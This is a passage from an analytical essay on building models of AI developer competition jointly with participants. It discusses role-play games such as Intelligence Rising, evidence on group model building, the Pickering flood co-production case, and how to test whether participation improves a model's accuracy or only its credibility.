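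These checks suit a model of how an office *should* decide, because participants can judge whether they find a rule fair, and no record of past decisions could settle that. Ruleset 1, however, describes how offices decide now, so it can be wrong. None of the procedure's seven steps compares its output with actual decisions, though the country teams may have done so. A model of AI competition resembles Ruleset 1. If a developer's staff say they always delay a release after a bad test, the modeller has to check whether they do, even if all the participants find the rule reasonable.

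### Games about an AI race

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, participants act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and as AI developers, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version that went through two years of development and more than 30 events, each with 3 to 70 participants. *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists five current versions for different audiences, including an educational board game and a free-form role-play for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has overseen the game since 2022.

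In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. They conclude that races between developers are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that corporate and national interests are hard to align. Players often reached international agreements, but these did not always hold. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises changed the course of many games.

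The forty-three games share a set of rules and a small group of designers, so they are weaker evidence than forty-three independent games would be. If the designers believe that racing is dangerous and write this into the consequences of players' moves, racing will go badly in game after game, and we can learn little from that about real races. Players' choices are more informative, particularly when the rules didn't push players towards them. Much of the evidence also comes through facilitators, and some of the people interpreting it helped to design the game.

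Intelligence Rising could become the role-playing half of a companion model. Its facilitators would have to record each developer team's choices and what the team knew about its rivals when it made them. A modeller could then write rules that reproduce those choices, use the rules to simulate thousands of races, and ask the players to explain any results they found implausible.

At least one leading developer has taken an interest in such games. At the SXSW London session *Decision-Making at the Edge* in June 2026, speakers from Google DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Technology Strategy Roleplay presented Science 2030, a role-playing simulation of the next five years of AI for science. AI for science is a much less sensitive subject for a company than how it treats safety when a rival is about to overtake it.

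### Who has been in the room

A small AI Safety Camp team built the feedback model of AI regulation. The team's report, *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, 2026), has four authors. The camp runs online for three months, and project leads choose their teams from the applicants (*Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual*). The project's aim, as listed in *AI Safety Camp 11*, was to map pathways to an international treaty pausing AI development.

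The team intended the model for activist organisations and policymakers, but it reports no sessions with either group or with any developer. It invites critiques and extensions, so outsiders can influence later versions, but they didn't help choose the loops in the first. Someone from a developer would probably have questioned the loop in which industry only obstructs regulation, since some AI executives have asked for a common limit.

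Researchers who build race models have also worked mainly with one another. In March 2025, Teesside University held a workshop on modelling AI governance, where researchers designed models and simulated them with language models. The 18 listed participants, including Han, Cimpeanu and Fernández Domingos, all came from universities or a public research institute, and none came from an AI developer or a regulator. They were well placed to find a mistake in a payoff table, but less well placed to notice that the table misrepresents how companies make release decisions.

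### A session with AI developers

A session on competition between developers could start from a crude agent-based model with three rules, each chosen because somebody in a company should be able to correct it:

| Rule in the starting model | Who could correct it | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A developer releases on schedule unless a test finds more than a 10 per cent chance of serious failure | People who have sat in release meetings, including the head of safety testing | What happened the last time a test went badly? |
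| A fixed share of computing power goes to safety research | Whoever allocates computing power | Which teams lost out the last time chips were short? |
| A developer copies its closest rival's last move | Product and strategy managers | What changed in the weeks after that rival's last release? |

Each question is about a particular event because people describe what they did more reliably than what they generally do. The modeller should ask for participants by role. In the Albany project, a "gatekeeper" inside the client organisation helped to decide who took part. At an AI company, the gatekeeper would probably work in the legal or policy department and, if the modeller didn't specify roles, might send colleagues who are used to speaking in public but have never decided on a release.

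The session also needs people from outside the companies. Former employees can describe decisions without a manager listening, business customers know whether they would pay for more testing, and external evaluators have seen how several companies respond to bad results. Someone should also represent people who use no AI product but would be harmed by an accident, since most race models count only the developers' losses.

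One correction can change what the model implies. Suppose the starting model lets a developer either release to everyone or delay for two months, and participants explain that they would usually release to a tenth of their customers first. A test has found a 10 per cent chance of a failure that would cost 100 after a full release and 10 after a limited one. The expected costs, including customers lost to rivals, might be:

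| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 10 | 10 |
| Delay for two months | 4 | 12 |
| Release to a tenth of customers | 2 | 4 |

In these figures, strong competition triples the number of customers lost. In the model, a developer that can only delay or release fully switches from delay to full release when competition gets tougher. If a limited release is also possible, the developer chooses it at both levels of competition. A modeller would still have to ask which failures a limited release makes smaller, since it would do nothing about an accident inside the company before any customer had access.

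After correcting the rules, participants could play them as a game. Each player would receive the same test results, but a rival's release would be randomly set at one month or six months away. Eighteen people making ten decisions each would produce 180 decisions, roughly the number needed to detect a reaction as strong as that of the volunteers in the race experiment, though more would be needed in practice because one person's decisions resemble each other. The players would have nothing at stake, so the modeller should treat the result as a rule to test against real releases.

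### What developers could not say

Employees usually can't disclose budgets, unreleased products or test results, but they may be able to tell a modeller that a rule is wrong, or that a figure is too high, without giving the right one. For sensitive yes-or-no questions, survey researchers use a method called randomised response. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully otherwise, so no single answer incriminates anyone. Suppose 13 of 20 people say yes to "Has your team shortened a safety test because of a rival?" About 10 of those answers come from the coin, which leaves about 3 truthful yeses among the other 10 people, or 30 per cent. But the standard error is about 21 percentage points, so with a group this small the true figure could be anywhere from almost none to well over half.

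Competition law is a greater obstacle to putting several developers in one room. American and European law forbid competitors to make agreements that restrict competition, and European authorities can treat an exchange of plans for future prices or output as an infringement in itself. The modeller wants developers to say things like "We would bring our launch forward if you announced yours", but a company's lawyer would not want anyone to say this to a competitor. Discussing a common pause could raise similar legal problems.

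The modeller could meet each company separately, ask mainly about past decisions, and publish only rules that combine several companies' answers. The companies would then miss the interaction that makes a game useful, but each could play against a programmed rival. With so few leading developers, readers might be able to tell who said what even from combined results, and the companies' lawyers would have to review the results before publication.

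Commercial interest is harder to design around, because a false correction can sound as knowledgeable as a true one. A developer gains if the model shows that competition never affects its safety work, or that only expensive licensing, which small rivals can't afford, would make the industry safe. Some precautions would help:

- Participants correct the rules before they see what the model implies for any policy, and the modeller then freezes the baseline, as Liu and colleagues recommend.
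- Each correction comes with a past case that somebody outside the company can check, if necessary under a confidentiality agreement.
- When a correction favours the person proposing it and nobody can check it, the modeller runs the model both with it and without it, and reports both results.

An admission that a company shortened a test under pressure deserves more weight than a statement that it never would, because the speaker gains nothing by making up the admission.

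The work itself would take fairly little time. If five companies each took part in a project the size of the one in Albany, their staff would spend about 340 hours on it in total. The modellers would spend about 515, assuming they repeated the planning, meetings and reports for each company but built only one model. Reconciling five sets of corrections would add to this, but even twice as many hours would be about one person's work for a year. Persuading the companies to send the right people and let them speak would be much harder.

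## Whether taking part makes a model more accurate or only more trusted

The case for co-construction, or building a model jointly with the people it describes, depends on four claims:

1. People inside a system know how decisions are made there, and outsiders don't.
2. They will tell the modeller.
3. The modeller can build what they say into the model.
4. The changed model then does better on an independent test.

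If any of these is false, the model may be no more accurate, but participants may still trust it more because they helped make it.

### From inside knowledge to a better forecast

People don't always know why they decide as they do. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but nearly all of them denied that its position had influenced them. A chief executive who says that rivals never affect release dates could likewise be sincere but wrong. Staff are more reliable on procedure, such as who has to approve a release and what happens after a failed test, so a modeller can use what they say about it without accepting their explanation of motives.

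Participants may also withhold information. A company has most reason to hide the rules that a regulator most wants to know, such as how far it will cut testing to catch up with a rival. Much of its routine has no strategic value, though, and former employees or customers can contradict a false account of it.

Modellers can also lose participants' knowledge when they turn a discussion into a program. In *Group Model Building*, Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom reviewed 81 projects in which clients helped to build a system dynamics model. Of these, 52 had clients who were not students and produced a model with equations, but only 31 of the 52 reports mention clients contributing to the equations. In eight projects the clients' own staff built the model, and in nine the clients could suggest changes to the consultants' equations. In most of the others, clients supplied estimates or sketches.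 Modellers can reduce the loss by asking participants to approve the model's numbers as well as its causal links.

Adding a real effect to a model can make its forecasts worse if the size of the effect is poorly known. Suppose developers cut two weeks of testing when a rival is about to release a product. A model that omits this effect is off by two weeks in those cases, a squared error of 4. Staff tell the modeller about the effect but not its size, and the few public cases give an estimate with a standard error of three weeks. Adding the effect at its estimated size raises the expected squared error to 9. If participants can help reduce the standard error to one week, the expected squared error falls to 1. Whether participation improves a forecast therefore depends on how precisely people can describe what they know, and only a test can show that.

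### What the evaluations measured

Most of the evidence concerns group model building. In 1997 Akkermans and Vennix, in *Clients' opinions on group model-building*, wrote that little was known about its effectiveness apart from anecdotes and consultants' assurances. The 81 cases that Rouwette and colleagues reviewed had these results:

| Outcome | Cases reporting it | Cases reporting its absence | Cases not mentioning it |
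|---|---|---|---|
| Insight into the problem | 67 | 4 | 10 |
| Consensus | 37 | 3 | 41 |
| Changes in the organisation | 33 | 3 | 45 |
| Better communication | 31 | 1 | 49 |
| Commitment to the results | 27 | 3 | 51 |

Of the cases in the review, 40 assessed consensus and 30 assessed commitment. (The review's breakdown of the 37 positive results on consensus adds up to only 27, so one of its figures is probably a misprint.) The review has no category for the model's accuracy, so it can't show how many teams compared their model with later data.

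In 19 cases, the organisation reportedly benefited from changes it made after the project. These reports come closest to testing the models against reality, but an organisation can also improve because its managers talked to one another or because its market recovered.

Most of these results rest on participants' impressions. Rouwette and colleagues warn that clients and consultants may play down failures to save face, and that one person can dominate a group discussion evaluating a project. Only two of the 81 studies measured insight and consensus objectively. Both found more insight. One found no significant increase in consensus, and the other found more agreement about goals but no significant increase in agreement about strategy. The reports of consensus in 37 of 40 cases may therefore be too favourable.

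The published version of the review, *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), covers 107 cases. Rouwette and Franco report in *Engaged Decision Making* (2024) that the evaluation in 88 of them relied mainly on observation and personal reflection. They also looked for studies published between 2000 and 2020 that checked whether modelling with groups had delivered its claimed benefits. They found 12, and 11 of these were about group model building. The benefits they list include better communication, shared understanding, new knowledge, consensus and commitment, but not a more accurate model. They cautiously conclude that the methods help teams communicate, understand a problem and agree on it.

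Quantitative studies of group model building have become more common. In *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016) counted at least 45 since 1987, including controlled experiments. They found some evidence that group model building supports communication and consensus better than traditional facilitation, and asked future researchers to add more objective measures to their surveys. In *Evaluating long-term impact of qualitative system dynamics workshops on participant mental models*, they followed up on four workshops after 12 months to see whether participants' new insights had lasted, which would not show whether those insights were correct.

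Controlled comparisons have been less encouraging. *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* (McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, 2009) compared 13 groups that used group model building with 13 that did not. Rouwette and Franco cite McCardle-Keurentjes's later thesis as evidence that the benefits seen in the field are difficult to reproduce under controlled conditions. The thesis concerns "hidden profiles", tasks in which each group member holds different information and the group can find the best option only by pooling it. These tasks have a known right answer, so researchers can check whether a group decided correctly as well as whether it agreed.

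More objective measures don't necessarily measure accuracy either. For *Assessing the efficacy of a group model building workshop*, Valcourt, Walters and colleagues (2020) interviewed participants before several community workshops and compared their answers with what the workshops produced. This method doesn't depend on participants remembering how their views changed, but it compares the workshops' results with earlier opinions, not with later events.

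Vennix and two colleagues use theories of persuasion to explain the effects of group model building. If they are right, a rise in commitment is poor evidence of accuracy, because a wrong model can also be persuasive. Decision conferences are a related method in which a group compares options with the help of a model. In a 1995 study of 26 such conferences, the best predictor of reported benefits was how open the participants were to change.

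### How residents changed a flood model

Pickering, a market town in North Yorkshire, flooded in 1993, 1999 and 2000. In 2001 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, applied to build walls along the river. Its consultants also modelled two reservoirs upstream, but concluded that only walls would reduce the risk enough. The walls turned out to be too expensive.

*Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011) describes how university scientists and residents worked together on a flooding problem. The group met six times between September 2007 and July 2008. The scientists had planned to use a detailed model of how rain moves through the landscape to see whether different land management would slow it down. At the second meeting, residents corrected official flood maps from memory, and the group marked places where something might hold water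 back. One idea was to build many small, cheap dams upstream, which the planned model could not represent.

The scientists had also written a simple teaching tool that simulated an inch of rain falling on already wet land and traced where the water went. They now developed it into a model of low earth dams, called bunds. Each bund lets water through up to a limit and stores the rest until it overflows. At the third meeting, the group used the model on laptops to try bunds of different heights in different places, and discussed obstacles such as a railway line. Most members came to think that upstream storage could reduce flooding at fairly low cost. One modeller said that they had "let the science question be framed by the competency group", the project's name for a group of residents and scientists.

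Participation therefore changed the model's structure and the options it could compare, rather than just supplying a few parameter values. The new model was also physically cruder than the planned one, since it didn't simulate changes in soil moisture. *Doing flood risk science differently* (Lane, Odoni and colleagues, 2011) presents the work as an experiment in scientific method. By the end, according to the paper, the work's purpose was as much to create a public able to intervene politically as to produce a solution.

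### What the 2015 flood could confirm

A scheme called Slowing the Flow later put the idea of holding water upstream into practice. Its second phase ran from April 2011 to March 2015 (Nisbet, Roe and colleagues, 2015, *Slowing the Flow at Pickering*). The scheme included a flood storage reservoir, 40,000 trees, restored moorland and more than 300 leaky dams, according to the British government's *Slowing the Flow scheme helped avoid Christmas flooding*.

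On Boxing Day 2015, after 50 mm of rain in 36 hours, these measures reduced the peak flow by an estimated 15 to 20 per cent. The reservoir accounted for about half of the reduction. Forest Research's *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* reports "a relatively high degree of certainty" that the scheme kept water out of a few homes and the museum.

This is good evidence that upstream measures can help the town, but much weaker evidence for the model that residents and scientists built. The flood tested what the scheme had constructed, including a large reservoir and thousands of trees, rather than the layouts of bunds that the group had tried on its laptops. The estimated reduction also depends on how high the river would have risen without the scheme, which nobody could observe and which the partnership that ran the scheme calculated itself.

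One flood is also weak evidence about a larger one. Suppose an upstream reservoir lets 10 cubic metres of water through per second and can store 100,000 cubic metres. If 15 cubic metres arrive per second for five hours, the reservoir has to store 90,000 cubic metres, which is within its capacity. If the same flow lasts eight hours, it would have to store 144,000, so it overflows after about five and a half hours. The consultants who thought upstream storage insufficient could therefore have been right about severe floods, even though storage helped in this one.

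To test the model itself, someone would have to run it with the structures actually built under the scheme and the rain that fell, then compare the result with the measured river levels. Running the consultants' model in the same way would show whether the residents' contribution had improved the predictions.

### What participation improved

In 2003 David Cash and colleagues argued that scientific information influences decisions on the environment when people see it as credible, salient and legitimate. By credible they meant scientifically adequate. Here credibility keeps its looser sense, so accuracy needs a row of its own:

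| Quality | Meaning | What happened in Pickering |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The model addresses a question that matters to the people deciding | Clearly improved, because the new model could represent small dams |
| Legitimacy | People consider the process fair and respectful of their interests | Probably improved, because the group included residents and was independent of the Environment Agency, which some local people distrusted |
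| Credibility | People have confidence in the model | Probably improved, because most of the group accepted that upstream storage could work |
| Accuracy | The output agrees with observations closely enough for its purpose | Unknown, because the 2015 flood tested the scheme rather than the model |

Making a model more relevant to its users' decisions can be worthwhile even if the model doesn't become more accurate. A rough model of an affordable option may help a town more than a precise model of walls it can't pay for. A regulator could benefit similarly if developers' staff pointed out that a model had left out limited releases.

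Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to improve one of these qualities can damage another. Pickering largely avoided this problem because the residents who corrected the model were also the people whose homes flooded. In AI development, the people with the most inside knowledge work for the companies that a regulator might restrain, while most of the people who could be harmed work elsewhere. Giving developers a large role in the modelling might make the model more accurate but lose everyone else's trust.

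### When participation makes a model worse

A group's average judgement is often better than a single member's because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose nine people estimate how many weeks of testing a developer cuts under pressure, and each is typically wrong by three weeks. If their errors are independent, their average is typically wrong by one week. If a senior manager speaks first and everyone repeats her figure, the average is still typically wrong by three weeks.

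Shared errors are harder to detect than a dominant voice. If the nine people learned the same story about a past release, their errors might have a correlation of 0.5, and their average would typically be wrong by 2.2 weeks. With a hundred such people, it would still be wrong by 2.1 weeks. A discussion that brings their answers closer together makes the group look more certain, but the error remains. A modeller can limit a dominant voice by collecting written estimates before anyone speaks, but reducing shared errors requires people who learned about the company in different ways, such as an external evaluator or a customer.

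*Group Model Building in a Pressure Cooker* (Gerrits and Vaandrager, 2017) describes a 2013 project in which 17 like-minded members of Rotterdam's municipal strategy department modelled how far the city could cut spending on waste and cleaning before services began to deteriorate. To save time, the researchers let the staff build the first version and didn't bring in outsiders, but asked the staff to collect varied data. Gerrits and Vaandrager concluded that these shortcuts worsened most of the outcomes they looked at, such as learning and communication. They used both shortcuts in the same project, so they couldn't tell which one was responsible. The staff had also started with a solution in mind, because their project document already mentioned handing some of the city's tasks to its residents.

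Participants who want a particular answer can bias a model without saying anything false. Suppose staff know of ten errors of similar size in a model. Five make competition look too dangerous and five make it look too safe, so they roughly cancel out. If the staff correct only the errors that make competition look too dangerous, each correction will match company records, but the model's overall result will be less accurate than before. Modellers therefore have to look for what participants left out, for instance by asking each company and its former employees which of the model's assumptions are too favourable to the company.

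Changing a single input can also change the advice drawn from a model. In Han and colleagues' model of a short race, a setback risk of 0.4 justifies regulation if skipping precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast, but not if it makes them twice as fast. Outsiders would find it hard to challenge developers who claimed the higher speed, because only the developers know how much their precautions slow them down.

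Critics of participatory AI design have a related worry, which they call participation-washing. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) describes the risk that companies will use consultation to make products look legitimate while keeping the power to decide. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, most of which consulted communities only on narrow details.

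The usual remedy of giving participants more power makes sense when they are the people affected by a system, but it could make matters worse when they are the companies that a model may help to regulate. A company that controls the question, the equations and the publication of results could present the model as the product of an open process. Developers should be able to correct the model but not veto its conclusions.

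### The case of AI developers

Co-construction with AI developers could help because their staff know things that outsiders can't see, including who can stop a release and how computing power is divided. Modellers can also build such rules into an agent-based model fairly easily. The weakest point is disclosure, because the companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet and a direct interest in what a regulator concludes. In Rouwette and colleagues' review, one project on a politically sensitive subject failed on insight, commitment, communication and consensus. Rules for AI companies are likely to be politically sensitive too.

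Taking part therefore seems likely to improve the model's structure somewhat, particularly where participants describe routine procedures that outsiders can check. There is much less reason to rely on developers' estimates of how they would respond to a new law. A regulator could treat each of the participants' corrections as a hypothesis from someone well informed but not impartial. The companies' approval of the finished model is very weak evidence of its accuracy.

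### A comparison that could settle it

Researchers could test the effect of participation by giving several teams the same model and public data. Half the teams, chosen at random, would revise the model with developers' staff. The others would spend the same number of hours revising it with outside experts, since extra work could improve a model no matter who does it. Comparing the revised models with the original would show whether either kind of revision had helped.

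Each team would register its program, probabilities and scoring rule before the events it predicts. These must be public and clearly defined events, such as a developer publishing its safety test results by the day it releases a new model. A developer's staff may already know what their company plans to do, and could change a decision to match a prediction. The comparison should therefore leave out the first six months and separately score predictions about developers that took no part. A model built with developers' help may simply contain inside information if it does better only on the participating companies. If it also does better on the others, the participants have probably taught the modellers how developers behave more generally.

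A suitable score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose developers publish their test results late in 60 per cent of releases that closely follow a rival's and in 20 per cent of others, and that half of all releases closely follow a rival's. Participants reveal this pattern, so the co-built model predicts 60 per cent for the first group and 20 per cent for the second, while the expert-built model predicts 40 per cent for every release. The co-built model would score 0.20 on average and the expert-built model 0.24.

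Researchers would need about 160 independent releases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this small. Five developers with four major releases a year each would take eight years to produce that many. If the true rates were 70 and 10 per cent, about 50 releases would be enough, and these would take less than three years. The comparison can detect a large advantage within a useful time, but probably not a modest one. Researchers could try the comparison first in an industry with many more firms and decisions, such as pharmaceuticals, though a result there might not carry over to AI.

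The effect on trust is much quicker to measure. Researchers could show officials the same projections from one model, truthfully tell a random half of the officials that developers helped build it, and ask everyone how much weight they would give the projections in a decision. Since both groups would see the same projections, any difference between their answers would be due to being told that developers took part, not to better predictions.
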